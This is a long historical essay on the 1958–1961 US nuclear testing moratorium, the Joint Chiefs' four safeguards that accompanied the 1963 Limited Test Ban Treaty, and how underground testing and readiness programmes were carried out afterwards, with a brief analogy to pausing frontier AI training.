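# Safeguards and funding guarantees that won weapons laboratories' acceptance of nuclear test bans

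## Why the weapons laboratories tested, and what the 1958–1961 pause did to them

A nuclear test ban is an agreement, law or declaration that limits or stops a country's test explosions of nuclear weapons. The United States has taken several such steps since 1958, including a 1963 treaty that ended its tests in the atmosphere and a 1996 treaty against all nuclear explosions, which it signed but never ratified. Each step limited the work of the laboratories that design American warheads. From 1963 onwards, presidents offered those laboratories and the armed services something in return, such as research money, modern facilities, better monitoring of other countries and readiness to resume testing. American officials call these promises safeguards, meaning measures that a country takes on its own, within a treaty's terms, to offset the risks it sees in the treaty. People who want to halt the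 training of the most capable AI systems face a related problem, since they too would be asking skilled and well-funded organisations to stop. The first American testing halt, from 1958 to 1961, came with no such bargain, and memories of it strongly influenced the later bargains.

### What a test was for

A nuclear test crew sets off a nuclear explosive and records what it does before the blast destroys the nearest instruments. Most warheads since the late 1950s work in two stages. Chemical explosives squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium until it starts a runaway chain reaction, and the energy from this "primary" ignites a thermonuclear "secondary". Physicists could calculate these events only roughly with 1958 computers, so they measured them in tests. They timed how fast the reaction grew at the start, filmed the fireball, and flew aircraft through the cloud to collect debris, which chemists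 used to work out the yield (the energy released).

Much of this testing was meant to prove new designs. Alfred Starbird, the general who ran the military side of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in January 1961 that warheads with more yield for their weight would let the country meet its targets with fewer missiles, aircraft and men. Other tests showed what an explosion does to its surroundings. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), gave the defense secretary a list of unknowns about these effects in the 1961 *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, September 29*. He wanted to learn how electromagnetic pulses damage electronics, how explosions black out radar and radio, and whether a high-altitude nuclear blast could destroy an incoming warhead. He thought underground tests could supply only very limited information of this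 kind.

The laboratories also tested for safety. A warhead should not produce a nuclear explosion if a fire or a crash sets off its chemical explosive at a single point, and designers call a weapon that meets this requirement "one-point safe". In December 1957 a Los Alamos safety test, Coulomb-C, released energy equal to 500 tons of TNT and put detectable fallout on Los Angeles, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), the fullest insider history of these years. William Ogle was scientific deputy to the commander of the Pacific test force and later led the test division at Los Alamos. The services also wanted proof of reliability, meaning that a complete weapon would work as its crew would use it, so in 1962 the Navy fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead.

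### Three laboratories and thirty-four senators

Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California designed the nuclear explosives. Sandia, which began as an offshoot of Los Alamos, engineered the rest of the weapon, including its fuses and firing systems. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, paid for all three. The University of California ran the two design laboratories under contract, and a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia. The Defense Department paid for most tests of weapons effects and supplied the ships, aircraft and troops for tests in the Pacific.

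In 1958 the two design laboratories disagreed about stopping tests. Livermore's director, Edward Teller, was determined to keep testing in any way negotiators might still allow, whether underground, in deep space or under the label of peaceful engineering. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought that a moratorium or even a permanent ban might benefit the country. He was not much worried about how quickly testing could restart, since a new weapon took about four years to get from test to stockpile and a few months' delay would hardly matter.

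The laboratories' opinions carried weight because the Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 can block one in a full Senate of 100. Few senators could judge for themselves whether a warhead would still work after years without tests, so they asked the Joint Chiefs. The Chiefs relied on the laboratory directors, whose staff had designed the weapons. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, judge that the Chiefs' testimony against a treaty would have doomed it. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history of the negotiations, President Kennedy held back from a final compromise on inspections, well before any vote, because he feared opposition from the military, the laboratories and influential members of Congress.

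President Eisenhower also had advice from outside the laboratories. In 1958 his new science advisory committee, under James Killian, told him that inspectors could monitor a ban and that a ban would favour the United States. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed, but Eisenhower followed the committee. He could do so without Senate approval because he was declaring a halt rather than submitting a treaty, so he had little reason to offer concessions for anyone's consent.

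### A halt by announcement

On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for one year from 31 October, if the Soviet Union did the same, while diplomats in Geneva negotiated a permanent ban. The laboratories spent the remaining ten weeks testing as many devices as they could. A Pacific series planned for about 25 explosions had already grown to 35. In Nevada, crews set off another 37 between 12 September and 30 October, and the two laboratories at times swapped firing sites to save days. The last device, Adams, was still hanging from its balloon when the deadline passed. The Soviet Union continued testing until 3 November, then stopped too.

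Eisenhower extended the halt to the end of 1959 and then let it lapse, promising only to give notice before any new test. Nikita Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. For its last twenty months, the moratorium was therefore mutual restraint without a formal commitment.

Ogle describes the test crews as exhausted when the halt began and mostly glad of the time to study a backlog of data. The president, the defense secretary and the commission had all said that they wanted the country to stay ready to test, but nobody had set a budget for it. Within months Eisenhower, worried about the dollar and the outflow of gold, was pressing for lower federal spending, and the commission cut about $10 million from its weapons operating funds for 1960. The Defense Department ordered an end to all preparations for weapons tests from 1 January 1960. That winter the commission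 still provided $3.3 million for construction to keep Livermore ready, and then $700,000 for Los Alamos, whose staff had complained of being left out.

The laboratory teams stayed together mostly because they had other work. Bradbury gave the Los Alamos test division the job of testing reactors for nuclear rockets, a project called Rover, which suited its engineers and field crews. Its radiochemists had years of debris samples to analyse. Los Alamos and Sandia built instruments to detect explosions in space. Livermore had Pluto, a reactor for a nuclear-powered missile, and Plowshare, a scheme to dig harbours and extract oil with nuclear explosives. A programme to improve seismic detection, meant to help police a test ban, also provided work. Neither it nor Plowshare fired a nuclear device during the pause, but the seismic programme in particular paid for tunnels, cables and planning at the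 Nevada Test Site. By the end of 1959 much of the testing effort at Livermore and Sandia had moved into the seismic programme, which employed many of the people whom a ban would have left idle.

Some skills did decay. The Los Alamos group that measured how fast the reaction grew split in two, and Ogle thought the laboratory came close to losing the ability to make this measurement. Another group, which specialised in detailed measurements inside thermonuclear devices, had very poor morale by the end of the pause. In March 1960 Bradbury warned that a return to testing would be awkward because most of his test people were by then committed to Rover. In July 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner told the commission's advisory committee that Los Alamos seemed to be losing interest in weapons research.

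The military organisation for tests overseas had no comparable second job, and it was dismantled. Its key part was a staff of about 60 officers and men at Los Alamos, who found out what each experimenter needed and arranged the shipping, housing and schedules. The Pentagon and the commission abolished the staff's parent task group in August 1959, a step that Ogle considered possibly the most damaging of the whole period. The Army withdrew from Eniwetok, the main Pacific test site, where it had kept about 1,000 people. The joint task force that had run the Pacific tests closed on 30 June 1961.

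The Air Force's test group for atmospheric explosions lasted a few weeks longer. In April 1961 its commander, Colonel Byrne, noted that the Geneva talks might end in a return to testing that year and asked his headquarters what tests it was planning. As far as Ogle could discover, nobody answered. The Air Force disbanded the group on 16 August 1961, about two weeks before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

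### Experiments with almost no yield

The pause also raised the question of how small an explosion had to be to not count as a test, and this question came up again in every later negotiation. A week after Eisenhower's announcement, Teller proposed that the laboratories be allowed to run any experiment whose nuclear yield did not exceed the energy of its chemical explosive. He also wanted to allow military explosions of up to at least 100 tons, arguing that nobody could detect them. Starbird rejected the second idea as politically unacceptable. He was more open to safety experiments, but said they would need the president's approval and a yield limit of a few pounds or less.

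Bradbury opposed even an exception for safety shots. He wrote in October 1958 that a safety shot with any nuclear yield would violate the spirit of the moratorium, and that outsiders could not tell it from any other explosion. He argued that if the moratorium was worth having, such a trivial exception would not change the balance.

Bradbury's laboratory nevertheless ran the best-documented programme of this kind. It consisted of hydronuclear experiments, in which the device holds so little fissile material that its nuclear yield equals that of a few pounds of explosive or less. The experimenter starts with a core too small to explode, fires the chemical explosive at one point, measures the neutrons, and adds a little more material for each new shot. The trend shows how a full core would behave in an accident. With Eisenhower's approval, Los Alamos carried out about 35 of these experiments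 in shafts on its own land between January 1960 and August 1961. According to the account the laboratory released in 1987, the largest nuclear yield was less than that of half a pound of explosive. The experiments showed that some weapons of the time were not one-point safe. Designers could correct part of the problem at once, but some changes had to wait for full tests.

Both sides of the later debate could use this result. Weapons that the laboratories had already designed and tested did contain dangerous faults, as the directors always warned, but the laboratories could find them with a method that released almost no nuclear energy.

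### September 1961 and after

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it fired its first shot on 1 September. American counts of the series differ. John Foster, a former Livermore director who wrote the foreword to Ogle's book, gives 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton and the largest at 63 megatons. The National Academies count 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days and put the largest at 57 megatons. These were estimates made from a distance, and Russian sources put the largest explosion at about 50 megatons. By any of these figures, the series was the most intense any country had yet carried out, and preparations must have begun well before the announcement.

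On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister offered to ban atmospheric tests at once. After two more Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume on 5 September, and the first American shot followed ten days later in Nevada. General Austin Betts, who had succeeded Starbird, told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than what they measured. Tunnels and shafts were available, partly because of the seismic programme, but instrument cable was scarce. In August Betts had estimated that the site could support perhaps four early shots with reasonable assurance of useful data. By the beginning of March 1962 the manager responsible for the test sites was warning that his crews could not sustain the pace much longer and that he feared industrial accidents.

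Resuming atmospheric testing took far longer. Kennedy announced on 2 November that he had ordered preparations, and Operation Dominic began in the Pacific in late April 1962. It consisted of about 40 explosions over six months, mostly of bombs dropped from aircraft near Christmas Island. The high-altitude shots from Johnston Island went badly. One Thor missile burned on its launch pad and contaminated it with plutonium, and the Bluegill shot succeeded only on the fourth attempt.

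| | Order to prepare or test | First US explosion | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground, Nevada | 5 September 1961 | 15 September 1961 | Cable, drilling, tired crews |
| Atmospheric, Pacific | 2 November 1961 | Late April 1962 | No task force, no ready site, presidential reluctance |

### How much of the damage came from the pause

Foster called the restart of testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly". Kennedy said that if the Soviet Union fooled the United States a second time, it would be America's own fault. Because of this experience, the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1963 a standing commitment to keep the country ready to resume testing.

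Ogle judged that most of the experienced test staff stayed through all 34 months of the moratorium. But the epilogue to his book, which four colleagues wrote after his death, quotes Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, who told a congressional panel in 1985 that the weapons programme had lost many people because of the moratorium. The two statements may be compatible, since a physicist who moved to rocket reactors was lost to weapons design but still available for a test. Neither man gave a head count. Thorn was testifying while Congress was again discussing limits on testing. Robert Brownlee, who led the government's programme for readiness to resume atmospheric tests, had suggested Ogle's book and helped write its epilogue. Ogle's remark about the staff goes against the interest of the people who commissioned him, which is a reason to give it more weight.

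The pause was only one cause of the Pacific organisation's collapse. By the spring of 1959 the leaders of the commission, the Pentagon and the White House all expected any future tests to take place underground or in space, and they stopped paying for other kinds of testing. The Defense Department was also reorganising its nuclear agencies, the Army wanted its men back, and the State Department disliked using Eniwetok, which the United States held in trust for the United Nations. Secrecy made things worse, and money alone would not have solved that problem. As late as July 1961 Betts refused Livermore's requests for construction in Nevada because reporters might notice and the news might upset the Geneva talks.

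Unreadiness also explains only part of the delay. In May 1961 Betts had estimated that a full overseas series would need 18 to 24 months of preparation, but the first explosion came less than six months after the order. In early October 1961 a senior Pentagon official thought that aircraft could drop test bombs within weeks. Much of the delay before November was Kennedy's choice, because he disliked atmospheric testing and still hoped for a treaty. The high-altitude programme supports the critics better. The Pentagon had noted that a proper series of three such shots would need 12 to 18 months and that it had only four or five months, so haste may well have contributed to the failures, although the immediate problems were mostly with the missiles.

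The comparison with Moscow is also weaker evidence than it seemed in 1961. Soviet testers had been idle for almost exactly as long as the Americans, yet they resumed with a huge series, so a pause of nearly three years evidently did not have to cripple a weapons establishment. The Soviet side looked readier because it had chosen the date and could prepare in secret, while the Americans learned of it only two days ahead.

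Thorn said that underground tests in the 1960s exposed faults in several weapon systems, and the epilogue concluded that a large part of the stockpile would have been in serious trouble if the pause had continued. During the pause, Thorn said, designers certified some weapons that they had never tested, because they trusted their calculations too much, and some of these later failed. The W38, a warhead for long-range missiles, partly fits this pattern. Eisenhower cancelled its only planned test in August 1958, but it still entered the stockpile in 1961–62, and no one had ever exploded one when the services retired it in 1965. On this account, much of the danger came from stopping tests while continuing to field new designs. A government could address it by resuming tests or by using only proven designs, but in 1961 the laboratories were still under orders to make as much progress as they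 could on new ones.

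## The Joint Chiefs' four safeguards and the 1963 treaty

On 2 July 1963, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water while leaving underground tests legal. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate. This time there would be a treaty, so Kennedy would need the Senate's consent and, in practice, the Joint Chiefs' support.

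Kennedy worried about what the Chiefs would say as a group. In a White House recording transcribed by the Acronym Institute, he said each had taken a separate position. He preferred this to a meeting where they might declare even an atmospheric ban a threat, because the news would leak while Harriman was in Moscow.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out their collective view in *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). They called a treaty of this kind "militarily disadvantageous", though they could not say by how much. It would stop the United States from testing bombs of 10 to 100 megatons, learning how electromagnetic pulses affect missile silos, and trying out missile defences under realistic conditions. They also thought the Soviet Union could get away with some cheating, such as an occasional explosion of up to 20 kilotons high above a remote part of the southern hemisphere. They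 concluded that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could put such a treaty in the national interest.

### Four criteria and a treaty that did not quite meet them

Four weeks later the Chiefs endorsed the treaty. They gave their reasons in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, which set out four criteria for an acceptable limited ban:

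1. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in any militarily important area of nuclear technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
2. Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously upset the balance of military power.
3. The United States must be able to withdraw without complications or undue delay if it had reasonable evidence of a violation or if its national interests were in danger.
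4. If the treaty did not completely satisfy the conditions on Soviet advantage and on cheating, it must bring "adequate compensatory advantages elsewhere".

Unlike the August list, the July list had included a sufficient rate of underground testing and a standing readiness to test in the atmosphere. In August the Chiefs still wanted both, but said they were not criteria for the treaty, presumably because they depended on U.S. actions rather than the treaty's terms. Both demands became safeguards. The clause about compensatory advantages was new in August. The Chiefs meant diplomatic and strategic gains for the country, not money for laboratories.

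The Chiefs acknowledged that the treaty had military disadvantages. The Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons, and the treaty would prevent the United States from catching up. The United States was probably ahead in small tactical weapons, but the Soviet Union could probably catch up eventually by testing underground. Either country could still build a missile defence, though a worse one than atmospheric tests would allow. The Chiefs were content with the withdrawal clause, which required 90 days' notice. They now thought that anything the Soviet Union learned by cheating would be a relatively minor factor "if adequate safeguards are maintained".

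The Chiefs never said outright which criteria the treaty met. Their finding about large weapons suggests that it came close to failing the first, but they got around this problem in two ways. First, they played down the weapons, which they had not considered important in the past. General Maxwell Taylor, who had succeeded Lemnitzer as chairman, told senators that the whole field of very high yields had "very little, if any, military significance". Second, they hoped that the treaty would deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and they wrote that these possible political gains offset the technological disadvantages. Taylor had sought such arguments from the secretary of state, asking him in the *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27* (Taylor, 1963) how far the treaty would reduce tension, restrain the arms race and widen the communist split.

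Little about the weapons can have changed between July and August. But negotiators had initialled the treaty in Moscow on 25 July, so a refusal in August would have meant publicly disowning the president's signature. When senators asked the individual Chiefs whether this had swayed them, only General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force suggested that it had, according to Time magazine: "I would think that I would have been against it." Admiral David McDonald said it was not decisive, and General David Shoup of the Marines said he had favoured the treaty before it was initialled. On this evidence, the initialling explains LeMay's support but not the Chiefs' overall change of position.

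### The safeguards one by one

The Chiefs attached four safeguards to their endorsement, which officials later called A, B, C and D.

Safeguard A was a programme of "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, meant to improve American weapons in every area of military significance. It addressed the risk that the Soviet Union would test underground, as the treaty allowed, while the United States did not. The American lead in small weapons would then disappear even if both countries obeyed the treaty.

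Safeguard B mattered most directly to the laboratories. The Chiefs asked for modern facilities and for programmes in theoretical and exploratory nuclear technology that would "attract, retain and insure the continued application of" scientific talent. They feared that staff would gradually leave, as had begun to happen at Los Alamos during the 1958–1961 testing pause. In October 1963, General Betts, who still ran the military side of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked Congress for new laboratory buildings. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), he said that the country had deliberately chosen to improve the buildings so that the staff would see that their weapons work still mattered. When Representative Craig Hosmer asked whether the purpose was partly psychological, to give top scientists "eyeball evidence"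 that something was going on, Betts replied, "Partly".

Safeguard C covered a sudden Soviet breach followed by a long series of atmospheric tests, as in September 1961. The United States would keep the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty or American security required it.

Safeguard D called for better monitoring to lower the chance that the Soviet Union could cheat undetected. Its wording went further than the treaty required, because the Chiefs also wanted to maintain their knowledge of Soviet and Chinese "nuclear activity, capabilities, and achievements", much of which would be legal.

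The Chiefs wrote that their "most serious reservations" concerned "a euphoria in the West" that would weaken vigilance and make the country and its allies less willing to pay for defence. They therefore wanted ratification to come with evidence that the West meant to maintain and improve its forces. None of the four safeguards was aimed specifically at this euphoria, but they could provide some of that evidence because they committed the government to visible work and to spending that Congress would have to renew every year. This may be why the Chiefs asked for an "aggressive" test programme when an adequate one would have met the technical need.

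The safeguard on readiness to resume testing drew the sharpest objection, and its opponents could quote Kennedy. In the Senate debate of 11 September, reprinted in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Strom Thurmond of South Carolina read out Kennedy's statement from March 1962, six months after the Soviet Union resumed testing, that "we cannot keep topflight scientists concentrating on the preparation of an experiment" that might never take place. Kennedy had also said that a large laboratory could not stay fully alert on standby, and that his administration had explored the idea thoroughly and found it impossible. Thurmond argued that nothing had changed. He said Soviet leaders could choose when to break the treaty and prepare for it, while the Americans would ruin morale if they kept setting target dates for tests that never came.

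The administration's answer depended on Safeguard A. The laboratories had been waiting to test from 1958 to 1961, but under the new treaty they would test continuously underground. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to the Senate in August that their regular programmes would include devices that might one day need an atmospheric test. The laboratories would develop these designs far enough to build the devices in about the time it took to prepare the test. This answer worked fairly well for the design staff, but it was less convincing for the ships, aircraft and crews of an overseas test force, which underground testing in Nevada would not keep busy.

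### How the conditions became commitments

The Chiefs' statement put conditions on a treaty, but only the president and Congress could meet them. On 14 August the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, a panel of the Senate Armed Services Committee led by John Stennis of Mississippi, adopted a motion asking the administration for details of all four safeguards. The next day Taylor testified before the Foreign Relations Committee that the Chiefs supported the treaty and that the president's position on underground testing had been effectively communicated.

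Gilpatric and Taylor each answered in a letter dated 23 August. The Chiefs had drawn up standards for judging each of their safeguards and had recommended that Gilpatric include them in his letter. He did so almost word for word, mostly changing "should" to "will". Taylor then told the Senate that the actions in Gilpatric's letter met the Chiefs' requirements "as presently foreseen".

Some of the safeguards required little new from the administration, which had already started work on them. Kennedy had said on television on 26 July that the country would remain ready to resume all forms of testing, and on 8 August, four days before the Chiefs' statement, he had promised the Senate an active development programme with underground tests. Crews were already dredging the harbour at Johnston Island, and the Atomic Energy Commission had begun to equip aircraft to measure explosions. In these areas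 the Chiefs turned existing plans into public promises with standards attached. The underground programme, however, grew beyond what the government had planned for that fiscal year.

Many senators were still undecided. A CBS broadcast of 3 September (transcript held by the Minnesota Historical Society) described three camps on Capitol Hill: "Yes", "No" and "Yes, if". On 9 September the Senate's two party leaders, the Democrat Mike Mansfield and the Republican Everett Dirksen, suggested to Kennedy that he restate his policy in writing. Before the letter appeared, Dirksen announced that he would vote for the treaty. According to a New Zealand newspaper, the Press (1963), he expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" in calming other senators.

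The president gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in the *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (Kennedy, 1963), dated 10 September. Four of the assurances matched the safeguards, though not always in the same terms.

| Safeguard | Standard in the letters of 23 August | Kennedy's assurance of 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| A. Underground tests | Pursue as many as feasible of the aims of unrestricted testing, at a pace that fully uses the laboratories | Tests "vigorously and diligently carried forward", with the necessary equipment, facilities, staff and funds |
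| B. Laboratories | Adequate budgets, modern facilities, and broad research that attracts and keeps able people | "Strong weapons laboratories in a vigorous program of weapons development" |
| C. Readiness | First tests within about two to six months, depending on the type | "A posture of readiness", with no deadline |
| D. Monitoring | Improvement wherever feasible and worthwhile, plus vigorous research | Facilities "expanded and improved as required" |

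Kennedy was firm about underground testing and the money for it. He was vaguer on timing, and he left out the earlier language about recruiting and keeping scientists. He added to the promise of strong laboratories a promise about strategic forces able to destroy an aggressor even after a surprise attack, which addressed the fear of euphoria. The remaining four assurances had little to do with the Chiefs' list: the treaty would not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war, it would not change the status of East Germany, the United States would act if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty, and work on peaceful nuclear explosions would continue.

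Dirksen read the letter to the Senate on 11 September. His support also helped blunt a hostile report from Stennis's subcommittee, which found "serious—perhaps even formidable" military and technical disadvantages in the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists, which had sent two witnesses to testify for the treaty, judged in its newsletter article *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) that the report lost force because its emphasis was so plainly military. It also thought that Stennis and Richard Russell, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, declared their opposition too late to sway many votes. The Foreign Relations Committee had recommended approval by 16 votes to 1.

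On 24 September the Senate consented to the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It needed 66 votes, so it would have failed only if fifteen supporters had switched sides. Nobody can say how many votes Kennedy's letter secured, but it would have been decisive on its own only if it had secured at least fifteen. The safeguards more likely mattered earlier, by keeping the Chiefs united behind the treaty. FAS noted that many senators, including powerful committee members, went along reluctantly. Divided or hostile Chiefs would have given them a reason not to.

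The Senate also defeated proposed reservations, and the safeguards did not become part of the treaty or a legal condition of ratification. They were public commitments by the president, and Congress would decide each year whether to fund them.

### Bradbury, Foster and Teller

The 1963 testimony gives little support to the claim, common in later accounts, that the safeguards won over the weapons laboratories as well as the Chiefs and the Senate.

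Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos testified for the treaty. FAS reported his technical arguments together with those of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and three scientists who had worked in the government: Harold Brown, Herbert York and George Kistiakowsky. They argued that the United States could have built very large bombs in the 1950s but had repeatedly chosen not to, and that owning such bombs gave the Soviet Union no significant military advantage. They saw little connection between the treaty and missile defence, where the hard problems were radar, computing and telling warheads from decoys. They also thought the United States did not need more atmospheric tests to be confident that enough of its missiles would survive an attack, since it had many of them and had spread them widely.

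None of these arguments depends on the safeguards, and Bradbury did not need to be persuaded. He had also thought in 1958, when nobody was offering the laboratories anything, that even a permanent ban might benefit the country. He may well have welcomed the promises, since he told Congress in October that Los Alamos had wanted the buildings now on offer for some time.

John Foster of Livermore took the other side. Kennedy had met both directors by 20 August, when he told reporters that he intended to keep the laboratories "activated and vital". Foster therefore had the president's personal assurance on the point that Safeguard B covered, yet FAS still counted him among the main opposing witnesses. However, J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that every witness except Teller thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. The two accounts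 are hard to reconcile. Foster may have kept to technical matters, like most of the scientific witnesses, and Fulbright may not have counted a list of technical losses as a verdict on the treaty. Even if so, Foster's case does not show the safeguards winning over a director.

Edward Teller, a former director of Livermore and its best-known physicist, told the senators that signing the treaty had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be a much greater one. He thought there was a good chance that the tests of 1961 and 1962 had given the Soviet Union a "decisive lead". He believed that Khrushchev now knew how to defend his country and had signed to stop the Americans from learning how to defend theirs. Teller's main concern was missile defence, which he believed might decide whether the United States survived, although he admitted that a working system could cost $50 billion.

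Teller explained why Safeguard C could not satisfy him. Russell Long of Louisiana asked what would happen if the Soviet Union built a missile defence and then broke the treaty just long enough to prove that it worked. Teller replied that Soviet testers could set off 100 or 500 explosions in a week, while the Americans would be lucky to begin meaningful tests within three months. If the Soviet results were good, he said, "they will have won the world". By Teller's reckoning, the United States could lose even if the administration kept its promise to carry out first tests in two to six months.

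Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, also doubted the value of speed, but for the opposite reason. He thought a 90-day delay hardly mattered because a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop. Bradbury had made much the same argument about readiness in 1958. Kistiakowsky's view seems sounder. Teller's scenario required the Soviet Union to install a complete missile defence before testing whether it worked, and McNamara testified that any system the Soviets were likely to deploy soon would probably be no better than Nike-Zeus, which the Pentagon had judged too ineffective to deploy.

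The four men who had directed Livermore since it opened in 1952 split over the treaty, so opinion did not simply follow the laboratories' interests either. York and Brown supported it, while Teller and Foster opposed it. York and Brown had both gone on to run research for the whole Defense Department, where nuclear design was one of many concerns, and this may have influenced them as much as any argument about yields. Brown told the senators that he was "a dear personal friend of Edward's" but disagreed with Teller about the treaty.

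The scientists were so divided that some senators were unsure how to decide. Thomas Kuchel of California offered to put his "tattered senatorial toga" on the chemist Willard Libby and asked how Libby would decide. Libby answered that a senator had to make up his own mind. "You can give me my toga back", said Kuchel. The Chiefs had agreed on a common statement, so senators could rely on them more easily than on the laboratories.

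### Would legal underground testing have been enough?

A simpler explanation for the laboratories' acquiescence is that the treaty let them keep testing. In their July memorandum, the Chiefs wrote that enough underground testing could keep the laboratories busy, retain their most important scientists and bring progress in some areas. They wrote this before anyone had agreed on Safeguard B, which was supposed to achieve the same things.

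The Chiefs' different responses to two proposals that summer support the same conclusion. On 22 June they judged a comprehensive ban incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided adequate inspection on Soviet territory. By 12 August they had accepted a ban that permitted underground tests. The comparison is imperfect because the limited treaty also removed the need for inspectors, and disputes over inspection had been a major difficulty with a comprehensive ban. Still, it does show that the Chiefs were far easier to satisfy when a ban did not cover underground tests.

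In their July memorandum, the Chiefs assumed that underground tests would continue, but they still found the treaty disadvantageous. They worried that the government might not use its permission to test, through complacency or thrift, just as it had neglected readiness after 1958. Safeguard A was essentially a promise to use that permission fully, so legal testing and the safeguards overlap as explanations for the treaty's acceptance. Legal testing probably mattered most to the laboratories, since it preserved their central activity whatever happened to the other promises. The safeguards mattered more to the Chiefs and hesitant senators, who needed to believe that the government would keep paying for the tests the treaty allowed. A comprehensive ban could also offer modern laboratories, readiness and monitoring, but it could not include Safeguard A, and the events of 1963 give no evidence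 that the other three safeguards would have been enough.

### The price and what it bought

Some supporters of arms control thought that the administration had conceded too much. FAS reported that discussion of the safeguards became so intense that several witnesses said the treaty might speed up the arms race. The *New York Times*, which hoped that Americans would see the treaty as a step towards peace, pointed out in an editorial that its purpose was not to accelerate the arms race again.

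The official texts gave these critics considerable support. Gilpatric had promised to pursue as many of the goals of "unrestricted testing" as feasible through underground tests, and had added that the rules for such tests would be no stricter than the spirit of the treaty demanded. Kennedy had promised that underground tests would continue until other nations changed their policies enough to make a wider treaty possible. A country that kept both promises would give up some kinds of test, and all testing outside the underground environment, but it would hardly give up developing new weapons. Fulbright himself told the Senate that the agreement was "in no way a disarmament treaty".

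Most of the technical witnesses did not accept that the treaty would make the arms race worse. It ruled out some developments, especially the testing of very large bombs, and several witnesses suggested that the ban did not by itself call for a great increase in underground testing or readiness. On this view, the safeguards were partly an addition made for political reasons. McNamara went further and argued that the treaty would "retard Soviet progress and thereby prolong the duration of our technological superiority". This appeal to American advantage helped with doubtful senators but would not have reassured anyone who hoped for restraint on both sides.

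The better reply to the critics was about fallout, and it held even if the treaty did not slow the arms race. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959, and public protest against testing grew as people learned of the danger. Vance Hartke of Indiana told the Senate that he expected the Soviet Union to break the treaty but would vote for it anyway. He said that ending the tests might save infants from death and crippling illness, so the treaty would have served a useful purpose if it lasted "just a day or a week or a month".

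Hartke's point holds even if the critics were otherwise right. An underground explosion normally leaves most of its radioactivity in the rock, so extensive underground testing in Nevada took away little of the treaty's health benefit. France and China limited that benefit by refusing to sign and later testing in the atmosphere, but the three original signatories had carried out nearly all the atmospheric tests before the treaty.

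The critics had a stronger case about the prospects for further arms control. When the Senate approved the treaty, FAS called on the nuclear powers to ban underground tests as well, and saw no reason why better detection technology could not settle the dispute over inspections. In the same newsletter, it relayed reports that the senators' reluctance was already hampering Kennedy's plans for further agreements.

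## How the 1963 safeguards were carried out, 1963–1993

The Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force on 10 October 1963. The Joint Chiefs sent the defense secretary regular status reports on all four safeguards, sixteen of them by 1979. Underground testing lasted longest because the laboratories and the military services used it constantly. The effort to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests began well, but the government cut it back after six years.

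### More tests than before the treaty

The United States averaged about 16 tests a year from 1951 to 1957. From 1964 to 1970, when all its tests were underground, it averaged about 45 a year, with 56 in 1968. The rate then fell to about 20 a year in the 1970s and 15 in the 1980s. Even so, about two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

Much of the demand arose because the Pentagon began putting several warheads on one missile in the 1960s, and later aiming each of them at a different target. The laboratories had to design warheads small and light enough to share a missile. These warheads also had to survive other nuclear explosions, because several would arrive within minutes or even seconds of each other, and the Soviet Union was building nuclear-armed interceptors. According to *Defense's Nuclear Agency, 1947–1997* (2002), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's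 official history of the Pentagon's nuclear weapons office, when planners expected bombers to deliver most nuclear weapons, nobody had considered what one weapon would do to another.

Test crews studied how X-rays from a nuclear explosion would affect missile parts in tunnels in Nevada. They put the nuclear device at one end of a long pipe and the parts at the other, and pumped out the air so that X-rays would reach the parts much as they would in space. After the X-rays passed, heavy doors slammed shut to hold back the blast and debris.

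In July 1971 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on a ban on all tests and sent written questions to Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study of the safeguards for Congress, quotes his reply (Medalia, 2009). Walske wrote that the tests since 1963 had given the country "fairly reliable knowledge" of how vulnerable its missiles were during launch and re-entry. Without those tests, he wrote, its missiles might have been only "a fraction as effective" against defended targets as Poseidon and Minuteman III, the new multiple-warhead missiles of the Navy and the Air Force. He thought the country most likely could not have developed an effective missile defence without them either.

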